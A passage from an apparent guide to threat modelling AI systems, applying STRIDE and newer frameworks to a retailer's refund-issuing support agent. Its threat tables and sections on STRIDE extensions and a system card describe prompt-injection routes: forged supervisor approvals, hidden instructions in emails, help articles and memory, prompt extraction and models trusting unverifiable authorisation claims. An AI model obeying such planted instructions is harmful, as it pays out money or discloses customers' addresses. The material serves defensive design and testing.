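The reviewer asks an extra question about the log because logs are almost always the defence against repudiation, as Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* (2007) explains. Someone who wants to deny an action therefore has a reason to attack the log.

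The pattern reflects the flaws for which Microsoft issued updates, and Shostack suggests that other organisations might extend or replace it. For example, the table has no question about information disclosure by an interactor, though he thinks that category would describe some privacy problems well. A retailer worried about what the provider does with customers' prompts should add one.

The number of questions grows quickly. Adding the missing editor, publishing program and log viewer, with the four flows they need, would bring the total from 59 to 85. Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare system has five interactors, seven processes, four stores and 33 flows, which makes 164 questions if one store counts as a log. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a small company's system that reads customers' emails and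 writes market reports. Its two interactors, ten processes, seven stores and 27 flows would produce 166 questions, not counting any extra ones for logs.

Many of the answers are short. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* shows a tiny diagram with at least 18 threats and says that many or most of them aren't meaningful. For the retailer, disclosure from the article index isn't a meaningful threat, because the articles are public. The reviewer should still write down "public by design", because an empty cell could also mean nobody looked.

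Other cells need more thought, and prepared questions help. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Trees*, provides branching lists of the ways each kind of threat can occur. Hernan and colleagues apply an earlier set of questions to a sales-reporting system. One question is whether a flow has any defence against replay, where someone sends a valid message a second time. It led them to a threat they had missed, that a salesperson could submit the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii. The support agent could have the same problem in flow 5 without any attacker. If the connection drops after the tool runner issues a refund, the tool runner may ask the model again and issue another one.

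Threat modelling should cover the rest of the system as well as the model. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) stress that systems built on language models inherit the threats of ordinary software. They cite a flaw in open-source software used by ChatGPT that leaked some users' names, email addresses and payment details.

### Element by element or interaction by interaction

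A reviewer can also go through the diagram by interaction, asking what could go wrong when one element sends something to another. For example, the reviewer would consider the model sending a refund request to the tool runner, rather than reviewing the two elements separately.

Two experiments compared these methods. In the first, 110 students worked in teams. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) describes the second, which repeated the first with 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, who had about half as much time. These students analysed a home-monitoring system, and the researchers compared the threats they identified with a reference list.

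| Average per team | First study, element | First study, interaction | Replication, element | Replication, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| False threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |
| Hours spent | 3.5 | 3.95 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Neither study found a significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour, and the small differences in the table point in opposite directions. This doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. Mbaka and Tuma also tested for equivalence but couldn't establish it, and with only 22 teams they could easily have missed a real difference.

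Results varied much more between teams than between methods. In the replication, teams' precision ranged from zero to 87%, and one team listed 70 threats, of which 7 were correct. The researchers counted any threat without a proper description as false, which explains some of the errors. But a missing description is also a practical problem, because a reviewer at the retailer couldn't act on the bare entry "tool runner: tampering".

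In both studies, the students found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four kinds. These two columns deserve extra time in a review of the support agent, because its worst threats include unauthorised refunds that nobody can trace.

Since neither method has a proven advantage, the retailer could go through all 59 cells by element, then apply the by-interaction method to the five flows that cross a trust boundary. The second pass is short and can reveal problems that neither element has on its own. Hernan and colleagues warn that threats often appear only when systems are joined. Microsoft similarly says in its newer guidance that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries, although it gives no data.

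### Six threats written out

A useful entry names the person who might act, the route, the effect and the asset at stake. Here is one for each category.

| Category and element | Actor | Route | Effect | Asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing of the supervisor | A dishonest customer | An email that imitates the supervisor's approval message | The model reports a 400-euro refund as approved, and the tool runner pays it | Refund money |
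| Tampering with the article index | Someone with a stolen editor's password | A hidden line in the returns article, which retrieval puts into prompts | Replies send customers to a fake payment page | Customers' money and trust |
| Repudiation by the customer | A customer who hid an instruction in a delivery note | The log records the refund but not the prompt that led to it | The customer blames the agent, and the retailer can't show otherwise | Evidence for recovering the money |
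| Information disclosure in the reply | A violent former partner who knows an order number | An email asking where the parcel is going | The reply gives the customer's new address | The customer's safety |
| Denial of service against the hosted model | A vandal | Thousands of very long emails, each requiring a paid call to the model | The retailer reaches its usage limit and real customers wait | Customer support, and the provider's bill |
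| Elevation of privilege in the tool runner | A dishonest customer | Emails telling the model to issue many refunds of 90 euros | The customer gains the power to issue refunds | Refund money |

Four of these threats use prompt injection, but each needs a different fix. A reviewer who wrote only "prompt injection" would probably have found one fix for all four. For the first, the retailer should accept approvals only through flow 7, from a supervisor who has logged in, and never as text from the model. For the second, it should control more tightly who can edit articles. For the third, it should log the whole prompt, and for the fourth, it should set limits in the refund software.

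The choice of category matters less. Someone could reasonably call the first threat elevation of privilege, since the customer gains the supervisor's power. Hernan and colleagues encounter a similar overlap and advise readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology".

### Rating two threats and choosing a response

For AI systems used at very large scale, Microsoft's 2026 guidance recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood to choose the kind of response. Frequent failures need automatic controls, while rare and severe ones may rely on escalation to a person. The guidance advises against multiplying impact by likelihood, as many organisations do, because at that scale a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can still happen thousands of times a day.

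The retailer is much smaller. At 2,000 emails a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about once every 16 months. But the advice to put impact first still makes sense, because attacks aren't random, and an attacker who finds the one email in a million that works will send it again.

Shostack also criticises DREAD, a scoring method Microsoft once added to its threat modelling, for producing numbers without defining their scales, which can make a judgement look like a calculation. The retailer can instead use low, moderate and high, with the meanings it gave them in its data classification.

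He lists four responses to a threat in order of preference. The best is to redesign the system so that the threat disappears. The second is to use standard defences such as access controls, and the third is to use custom defences, which need caution. The last is to accept the risk under the organisation's policies.

The elevation-of-privilege threat has a high impact, because many small refunds can add up to a severe loss. It is also likely, because trying it takes only an email. So the retailer needs an automatic control that works whatever the model writes. The tool runner could refuse to refund more than the customer paid, hold any refund that takes an order's total refunds above 100 euros, and stop automatic refunds when they reach a daily limit. If automatic refunds normally total 1,500 euros a day and the limit is 2,000 euros, an attacker can take at most 2,000 euros a day, and reaching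 the limit alerts the staff.

The daily limit creates a small denial-of-service threat, because someone could use it up on purpose and leave honest customers waiting for a supervisor. This threat belongs on the list, though the retailer may well accept the risk.

To test the fix, the tester should bypass the model and send requests directly to the tool runner, as if an attacker controlled everything the model wrote. The requests should include one for more than the customer paid, a series that exceeds the daily limit, and two sent simultaneously for the same order, in case both pass the check before the software records either. The tool runner should refuse or hold every request that breaks a rule. Because the tool runner is ordinary software, a correct result here is much stronger evidence than 50 emails to which the model happened to respond correctly.

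An address is less likely to be disclosed, because few customers are in hiding and the former partner has to know an order number. The retailer has already rated the impact as high. Microsoft's guidance would allow human review for a rare and severe failure, but a supervisor can't read 2,000 replies a day, and an address can't be recalled once it has been sent. A better option is to redesign the prompt assembler so that it leaves out addresses and passes any question about them to a person, who checks the sender's identity before answering.

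For this test, the retailer creates a fake order with an invented address and sends an email about it from an unrelated account. The tester then searches the assembled prompt for any part of the address, including the town and postcode. Checking only the reply isn't enough, because the model might leave the address out this time and include it next time.

Microsoft calls both fixes architectural. They limit the damage when the model misunderstands or obeys the wrong person, as it sometimes will. Microsoft also asks teams to decide early what the system must never do. For the support agent, "never disclose an address" and "never refund more than the customer paid" would be good rules, and the retailer can enforce both in software. If a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to someone, Microsoft advises rethinking the feature.

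Microsoft's own earlier threat modelling method didn't assume that teams could remove risks completely, since Hernan and colleagues told teams to repeat the process until they were comfortable with the remaining threats. The guidance therefore exaggerates how new parts of its approach are when it says that traditional threat modelling makes this assumption. The stronger argument for treating AI systems differently is that their outputs vary.

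Failures will still happen, and Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context, recording which component took each action and flagging outputs that untrusted data influenced. These records would also help address the repudiation threat above. The log will be full of confidential text, so it needs the strict label the retailer has already given it.

### Whether diagrams help people check threats

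After one person lists the threats, someone else should check which are real, a step researchers call validation. This takes time, and Mbaka and Tuma (2024) point out in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* that there is no agreed definition of when a threat analysis is finished. The evidence on whether a diagram helps with validation is mixed.

In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024), Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked 24 master's students security questions about two applications, such as whether certain connections were encrypted and which service handled authorisation. Each student worked on one application with only the source code and a short description, and on the other with a dataflow diagram as well. Students averaged 6.75 out of 9 with a diagram and 4.79 without one, a statistically significant difference. The diagrams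 linked each element to the code showing that it existed. Students who said they used these links scored about four times as high for the evidence they gave for their answers.

These diagrams were unusually detailed, with notes on ports, encryption and authorisation, so students could sometimes read the answer directly from the drawing. The detail is still useful in practice, because someone checking a threat often needs these facts. But no one in the experiment had to find or judge a threat.

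In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to judge which threats in a list were real and which were fabricated. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, they considered the data flow diagram more useful, but having both diagrams did not significantly improve their judgements.

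The two results are compatible because Schneider and colleagues compared a rich diagram with none, while the students in the later study had another drawing that may have contained much of the same information. Both experiments used students, and professionals who know the system may need the diagram less or use it better. Mbaka and Tuma have proposed an experiment with practitioners that would test advice written by a language model, with and without a diagram.

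The retailer's diagram is worth drawing because the 59 questions come from it. The second reviewer should receive more than the diagram, though, because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues read the validation research as suggesting that descriptions of the system and the threats are sometimes more useful. Linking each element to its current configuration would also take little work, and such links helped Schneider's students a lot.

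### When to stop, and when to start again

Hernan and colleagues stop looking for threats when they have considered every applicable category for every element, along with any threats particular to the trust boundaries. They admit that this doesn't guarantee security, and that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. They also report that nearly every team that used STRIDE at Microsoft found a design issue it had overlooked, but they were promoting their own method and give no figures.

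The retailer can stop when four things are true.

- Each of the 59 cells contains a threat or a reason why there isn't one worth recording.
- Each threat has a response, an owner and, if the response is a fix, a test that the running system has passed.
- Someone who didn't draw the diagram has compared it with the system.
- The person who would answer for the loss has accepted the remaining risks in writing.

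This last person shouldn't be an engineer. Hernan and colleagues warn that the further designers are from the customer, the harder it is for them to know how much risk the customer will tolerate.

To get the fixes built once the list is finished, Shostack suggests recording threats as bugs and defences as features, since development teams already know how to handle both. Employees of the company that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied similarly asked for templates, a short training session and a connection to the ticketing system they already used.

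According to Microsoft's older advice, the threats to an element stay the same as long as the diagram is accurate and the design doesn't change. So a team should revisit the threat model whenever the diagram changes, at least for the parts affected. Suppose the retailer gives the agent a memory of past conversations. This adds a data store and two flows, one for writing and one for reading, which together raise nine new questions. The most important is probably whether a customer can plant an instruction in one email that the model follows when handling a later one. New tools, new sources of text such as attachments, and new readers of the log also change the diagram.

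Some changes can affect the risks without changing the diagram. If the provider replaces the model with a newer version, it may respond differently to a hidden instruction. Raising the approval limit from 100 to 500 euros changes one number in the tool runner, but each successful attack could then cost the retailer up to five times as much. The agent may also begin answering emails in a language nobody has tested it in, and Microsoft warns that models perform less predictably in languages with little training data. In these cases the retailer can keep its list of threats, but it should rate them again and repeat the tests. It should also run the tests on a schedule, because the provider may not announce every update.

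## What STRIDE misses in AI systems and what has been added to it

A finished STRIDE list can omit a threat because the analyst overlooked it, or because none of the six categories would have led anyone to look for it. Training and a second reader can help with oversights, but filling a gap in the categories requires new categories or another list.

### How much analysts overlook

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how many threats 57 master's students missed when they analysed an online newspaper's publishing system in teams of three to five. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a version with no security controls. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with logins and access rules, and drew much larger diagrams.

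| Average per team | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |
| Hours of work, all members together | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats per hour, not counting time spent writing them up | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Most of the threats that the teams reported were real, but they missed about two-thirds of the threats they could have found. One team found 53 of 55 threats, which raised the average recall considerably. Seven of the first ten teams found fewer than 30%. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so a reviewer's confidence that a list is complete is weak evidence that it is.

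The student teams missed the most threats under information disclosure and denial of service. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that everyone forgot under these headings. The students seemed overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. If different people overlook different threats, the retailer would find more of them by having two people fill in the 59 cells separately and then merging their lists.

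These figures are a useful human baseline for judging any tool, although professionals might do better than students, and precision was lower in the two later experiments that compared versions of STRIDE. The researchers took their reference list from STRIDE's own threat trees, so a threat that the trees leave out could not count as missed. The 36% recall therefore measures how thoroughly people apply STRIDE, not which threats STRIDE omits.

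### Whether the six headings fit

Four problems with AI systems are good tests of STRIDE's threat categories. One is excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power than its job requires.

| Problem | Example at the retailer | Closest heading | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An email makes the agent pay a refund or reveal an address | Elevation of privilege or information disclosure | Good for the effect, but neither heading describes the method |
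| Excessive agency | The tool runner's database account can also delete orders | Elevation of privilege | Partial, because the retailer granted the power itself |
| Poisoned data | An intruder edits a help article | Tampering | Good |
| Poisoned data | Customers send misleading emails that later become fine-tuning examples | Tampering | Partial, because customers are allowed to send emails |
| Harmful error without an attacker | The agent promises 60 days for returns when the policy is 30 | None | Poor |

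The argument for keeping the six headings is that prompt injection is a method of attack, and it harms the retailer only by damaging something a heading already covers, such as the secrecy of an address or the limits on who can issue refunds. Similarly, excessive agency is a vulnerability that makes other threats worse. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) partly supports this view, because it maps nine threats to AI agents onto both STRIDE and its own new scheme.

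But the headings exist to help people think of threats, and filing a threat under a heading afterwards doesn't show that the heading would have brought it to mind. An engineer who sees "information disclosure" beside the agent's reply may think of an unencrypted connection and never consider that the agent can follow instructions in a customer's email.

Errors without an attacker are a clearer gap in STRIDE. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat includes accidents, and some, such as a power cut that stops the service, fit STRIDE's categories. But a wrong answer about returns does not fit, because nobody has altered any data or gained any privileges.

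Some criticisms of STRIDE go too far. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) argues that STRIDE lacks the scope to address data poisoning, but he also credits it with identifying data tampering, which includes poisoning a training set.

The security firm Bishop Fox raises the different problem that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. This matters because the STRIDE questions for each element depend on its type. The problem has little effect on the retailer's review, since all three of the agent's processes get all six questions. It would matter more in a system where several agents keep memories and give each other instructions.

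### Redefining the headings for machine learning

Two unrelated frameworks are called STRIDE-AI. Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani introduced one in 2021 and extended it in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). The extended version starts from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to find the ways a product can fail. The reviewer lists the assets involved in building and running a model, such as training data, settings and the trained model. For each asset, the reviewer records what it is supposed to do, what it depends on, how it could fail and what would follow. The reviewer then matches each failure to a STRIDE heading.

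The other framework comes from Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, who pair each heading with one threat to AI.

| Heading | Property that Mauri and Damiani want to protect | Threat that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The model verifiably produced the output | A fake service imitates a trusted model |
| Tampering | No unauthorised outsider can change or add to the model's information | Someone poisons the data or the model |
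| Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Missing records make an output impossible to trace |
| Information disclosure | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Repeated queries recover training data |
| Denial of service | The model gives useful outputs, not noise | Costly inputs use up computing power |
| Elevation of privilege | Only authorised people can use the model and receive its outputs | A user gets past the model's safety training |

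A reviewer using either set of definitions could miss the retailer's most obvious leak, a reply that contains another customer's address. The leak is in the output, which Mauri and Damiani's definition permits, and it doesn't involve training data because the address came from the order database. The retailer should therefore ask these questions in addition to the ordinary ones.

Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality more precisely for training data. A model *F* is trained on a training set *f*, and a second model *F′* is trained on the same set with one entry, *e*, replaced by a random entry. The set is confidential if, whichever entry is replaced, someone who observes *F* can learn no more about *e* than someone who observes *F′*. For the retailer, *e* could be one customer's complaint in the fine-tuning set. Checking every complaint would mean training a new model for each, but the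 retailer could check a few of the most sensitive ones.

Their worked example, a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations, shows what this level of detail can reveal. Devices at each station sign the sensor readings, which prevents an attacker from inserting false ones. But the company adds the training labels later, so the signatures don't stop someone from changing a label. A reviewer who treated the training data as a single item could easily have accepted the signatures as sufficient protection.

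The method also finds failures that involve no attacker, such as unrepresentative training data, but these fit poorly under the STRIDE headings. Mauri and Damiani file defective requirements under denial of service, though they note that nobody has reported a direct attack on requirements. An engineer assigned a denial-of-service threat would probably check the servers first. The method also requires detailed knowledge of how a model was trained, which a retailer buying access to a provider's model doesn't have. The method becomes practical for the retailer only if the retailer fine-tunes a model.

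Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's method is quicker. The reviewer marks the trust boundaries, applies the six AI threats at each one, draws the possible attacks and scores each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The reviewer then multiplies the two scores to set the threat's priority, a practice Microsoft advises against for very large systems. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

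They tested the method on a chatbot much like the retailer's, which answered product questions and read customers' emails. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model from 2024. They tried 50 attacks three times each, and 80% succeeded. The success rate fell to 15% after they removed formatting codes from retrieved documents, marked the start and end of each email and strengthened the instructions.

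This is evidence that the fixes helped against those attacks, but not that the new headings helped, since a tester without them would probably have tried hidden instructions too. An attacker who knew about the markers might succeed more than 15% of the time. Even 15% is far too high for an agent that can issue refunds, so the limits in the refund software would still be essential.

### Adding a category or a set of layers

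*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six headings and adds a seventh, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, poisoned context (false or hostile text in the agent's memory or input), subverted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. Bandara, Hass and colleagues also built software that reads a diagram and lists the threats, and trained it on about 1,200 machine-generated examples. They published sample outputs but did not report precision or recall.

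A reviewer can use the extra category without the software. Asking about it for each of the retailer's three processes raises the number of questions from 59 to 62, but prompts everyone to consider attacks that the original headings don't name. Threats can be counted twice, because "A" describes a method and the other headings describe effects. For example, an email that triggers a refund belongs under both "A" and elevation of privilege. The retailer can avoid double counting by using "A" to find the threat and then recording it under its effect.

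Huang published MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A reviewer using it divides the system into seven layers and goes through a list of threats for each.

| Layer | At the retailer | One of Huang's threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The provider's model | A hidden trigger changes its behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Help articles and order records | Someone corrupts what retrieval finds |
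| 3. Agent frameworks | Software libraries used to build the agent | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers | An intruder moves from one machine to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs | Private data leaks through the logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Any AI used to detect fraud | An attacker learns to evade it |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, other services and the agent's tools | Someone manipulates the agent into misusing a tool |

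The reviewer then looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an intruder breaks into the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's store, which corrupts the next version of the model. A reviewer who examined each element separately could miss a sequence like this.

Huang's lists contain 50 threats, not counting those that cross layers, and many don't apply to a single support agent. For instance, the retailer doesn't need to consider false ratings in a marketplace for agents. Other threats, such as bias in security software, can arise without an attacker, so MAESTRO goes beyond STRIDE here.

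In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) build the layers into a program that scans an agent's code. In a sample agent, the program traced an unchecked path from a user's message through the model to tools that could run commands and read the database, which shows how several minor gaps can add up to a serious one. But a scan of code covers mainly the first three layers, and for another agent the program produced 204 recommendations. Leath and Huang also report that every agent with tools had critical findings. If so, a critical finding can't help a buyer choose between two such agents.

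The boundaries between MAESTRO's layers are uncertain. In the original version, layer 4 is the infrastructure and misuse of tools belongs to layer 7, but Leath and Huang describe layer 4 as the agent's interaction with tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for public review in June, has ten layers in three groups, so a team that sorted its threats into seven layers may have to sort them again.

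### Catalogues of attacks and risks

A catalogue lists known attacks or risks without prescribing how to analyse a system. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, groups attacks under 16 tactics. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

Each technique has a maturity mark that shows how strong the evidence for it is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting, while "demonstrated" and "realized" indicate stronger evidence. A reviewer with little time can start with the better-supported techniques, but the marks describe attacks in general, so a technique known only from research could still be easy to use against a particular system.

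ATLAS takes effort to use because it is long and keeps growing. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. The training organisation EC-Council has since counted 170 techniques. In October 2025 MITRE added a tactic that covers moving from one part of a system to another. In its description, MITRE warns that agents often have more permissions than ordinary users.

ATLAS is most useful for designing tests, since its techniques describe what an attacker would do. MITRE (2026) is also developing software to imitate attacks, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. But every tactic in ATLAS involves an adversary, so it won't help a reviewer find mistakes that happen without one, such as a wrong answer about the returns policy.

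OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes software security guidance, has a much shorter list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The list mixes methods, effects and weaknesses, which makes it untidy but quick to read. It includes misinformation, an error that STRIDE has no category for. OWASP has also published a separate set of threats to agents, and *Securing Agentic AI* draws on both that set and MAESTRO.

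### Three methods on one system

In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues reported the results of applying three threat modelling methods designed for AI to the small company's system that turns customers' emails into market reports. They had searched for published methods in June 2025, found 337 papers, narrowed them to eight and chosen three of those.

The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets, such as data and models. ADMIn starts from attacks on the dataset, model and input, which give it its name. ThreatFinderAI adds AI assets to the diagram and uses software that draws on ATLAS and an OWASP knowledge base. The researchers applied each method to the four processes that used AI and the data flowing in and out of them, then matched the threats they found to OWASP's ten risks.

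| OWASP risk | What it could mean for the support agent | Methods that surfaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model obeys an instruction in an email | ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI |
| Sensitive information disclosure | A reply reveals another customer's address | All three |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A library or model is already compromised when the retailer gets it | None |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone plants false text in a help article | All three |
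| Improper output handling | The tool runner acts on the model's text without checking it | None |
| Excessive agency | The agent has powers it doesn't need | None |
| System prompt leakage | A customer gets the model to reveal the retailer's instructions | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | A thief rebuilds text from stolen embeddings | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | The agent invents a returns policy | None |
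| Unbounded consumption | Long emails run up the provider's bill | All three |

None of the three methods found any threats for five of the nine applicable risks. The lack of supply-chain threats is striking because the company relied on a model from an outside provider. The methods probably missed these threats because none of them has symbols or threat lists for such dependencies.

Some blanks may have other causes. The researchers examined only the AI processes and their flows, which may have excluded parts of the system where other threats would have appeared. They also left a risk blank whenever the match was unclear. For example, the STRIDE-based framework did include evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour. This is close to prompt injection, although an engineer reading "evasion" might not think of an instruction hidden in a PDF. The result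 therefore only modestly supports the argument that the headings don't lead engineers to think of prompt injection.

The study covers one system and has no complete list of that system's real threats, so it can't measure what share of them the methods find. It also didn't test ordinary STRIDE on the same processes, which would have shown whether the additions were worth the effort.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including the one about how much effort regular use would take. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving people's behaviour, such as trusting a model's output too readily. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team on its own would not have caught data leaking through cloud services. These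 ratings are first impressions, since the participants hadn't used the methods themselves.

The team rated ADMIn below the other two for finding relevant threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest this was because many of ADMIn's threats concern models, and the company doesn't build its own.

### Choosing a catalogue

That explanation suggests judging a catalogue by how much of it concerns things the organisation controls or can ask its supplier about. The retailer buys its model and runs one agent, so it could complete the STRIDE table and then go through OWASP's ten risks. This would add little work and raise several points missing from the six threats in its worked example.

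- For the supply chain, the retailer should ask how the provider announces changes to the model, and keep a list of the libraries in its own software.
- For excessive agency, it should restrict the tool runner's database account to reading orders and recording refunds.
- For leaked instructions, it should keep passwords and fraud thresholds out of the prompt. A customer who then extracts the instructions learns little of value.
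- For misinformation, someone should regularly compare a random sample of replies with the published policies.

If the retailer fine-tunes a model, Mauri and Damiani's questions become worth asking about the training data and the resulting model. If it later connects several agents that share memories or give each other tasks, MAESTRO's cross-layer step becomes more useful. Testers who already have a list of threats can use ATLAS to turn those threats into realistic attacks.

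When mistakes could be as harmful as attacks, as with an agent that gives medical advice, the reviewer should also apply failure analysis to the agent's replies. One useful question from Mauri and Damiani is "In what way could the asset perform an unintended function?" For the support agent, one answer is that a reply could commit the retailer to a refund that no policy allows.

Using every catalogue would produce many duplicates and take time away from fixing the threats already found. A reviewer can try a second catalogue on one part of the system, such as the tool runner, and apply it to the rest only if it reveals a threat that needs a new response. The threat model should name the catalogue and its version so that the next reviewer can check only the entries that have changed.

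## Reviewing a model card

The reviewer can search the model card for information about the threats on the retailer's list, using the nine parts that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for a card as a rough guide to where to find it.

| Part | What belongs in it | What the retailer would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | The exact version the provider will serve |
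| Intended use | Planned tasks and users, and uses to avoid | Customer support, or a warning about letting the model handle money |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | The languages its customers write in |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds and how results vary | How often hidden instructions succeed |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them | Emails, not exam questions |
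| Training data | The same details, or at least an outline | Whether the provider trains on customers' prompts |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates for each language, and for long and short emails in each |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable risks and what the developer did about them | Risks to people whose addresses must stay secret |
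| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining warnings and advice | Advice on limiting the model's tools |

Mitchell and colleagues' summary has no prompts for ethical considerations, so that row follows the explanation in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022).

The entry for uses to avoid is inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One suggested warning is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of one. A buyer can check its own data against that limit in a few minutes, which makes the warning a good standard for judging the card's other entries.

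Developers may adapt the nine parts to their model, so missing information matters more than a missing heading. The two example cards in the original paper describe a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. Each model does one job, so its developer can state the intended use in a sentence. That isn't possible for a general-purpose language model, which is probably one reason model cards have become longer.

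### What a frontier system card adds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long, while the original proposal for model cards suggested one or two. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Anthropic relaxes some of Mythos's safeguards for organisations it has vetted.

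The capabilities chapter is the closest to the original card's quantitative analyses, and most of the rest is new. Anthropic reports whether the model could speed up AI research or help someone make a biological weapon, how well it can break into computers, and how it answers harmful requests. Other chapters cover the misuse and hijacking of agents, behaviour Anthropic did not intend, and the model's welfare.

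For the support agent, the chapter on agents and the alignment assessment are both relevant. In the first, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. In the second, it reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. A customer could exploit this by forging a supervisor's approval. A reviewer who searched the card only for "prompt injection" would miss this second finding, so it is better to search for each threat on the list in several different words.

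Anthropic notes which configuration it tested in each section, because a result for one may not apply to another. Results can also depend on the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, safety text in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The retailer writes its own system prompt, so it should look for the results without Anthropic's.

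Some of the original nine parts have hardly grown. A single paragraph lists the training data's sources: the public internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item on the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, despite a "lengthy system card". A separate policy lists the prohibited uses, so the reviewer has to open that too.

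Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside evaluators tested some versions of the model, and the research organisation METR's findings on how far the model could speed up AI research were consistent with Anthropic's. This independent evidence is useful, but it concerns a risk that has little to do with refunds.

Cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released the next version of both configurations on 9 November, ten weeks after the September card (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A card can also be corrected without any change to the model. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". The reviewer should therefore record the model's version, the card's date and the date of its latest correction.

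### Reading a claim in four steps

A reviewer can put each claim that matters to the retailer through four steps.

1. **Present.** Find out whether the card contains a claim about this threat at all.
2. **Specific.** Check whether the claim names a version, a situation and a result, so that a test could show it to be false.
3. **Supported.** Open the evidence and see whether it matches the claim.
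4. **Applicable.** Compare the test with the retailer's own system, customers and tools.

The reviewer can stop at the first "no" and send the provider a question. The next three sentences, about the model behind the support agent, are invented for practice.

- Vague: "The model has robust protection against prompt injection."
- Specific but unsupported: "Fewer than 1% of hidden instructions in emails cause the model to misuse a tool."
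- Sound: "With a refund tool and no extra safeguards, version 3.2 requested unauthorised refunds after 18 of 600 English emails containing hidden instructions (emails, settings and outputs in Appendix C)."

| Step | Vague | Specific but unsupported | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific | No, because "robust" could describe almost any result | Yes, it names the attack, the effect and a rate | Yes, it also names the version, tool and safeguards |
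| Supported | Nothing definite to support | No test, no version and no number of attempts | Yes, if Appendix C matches |
| Applicable | Unknown | Unknown | Partly, because the tool is similar but some customers don't write in English |
| What to do | Ask what the developer tested | Ask for the test report | Repeat the test on the support agent |

The vague sentence may be true, and so may the unsupported one. The retailer just has no way of finding out from the card.

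The reviewer should take the time to open Appendix C, rather than just note that it exists, and count the emails, read a sample and check that the outputs show 18 refund requests. If 500 of the emails were the same sentence with different names, the test covered far fewer distinct cases than the number of emails suggests.

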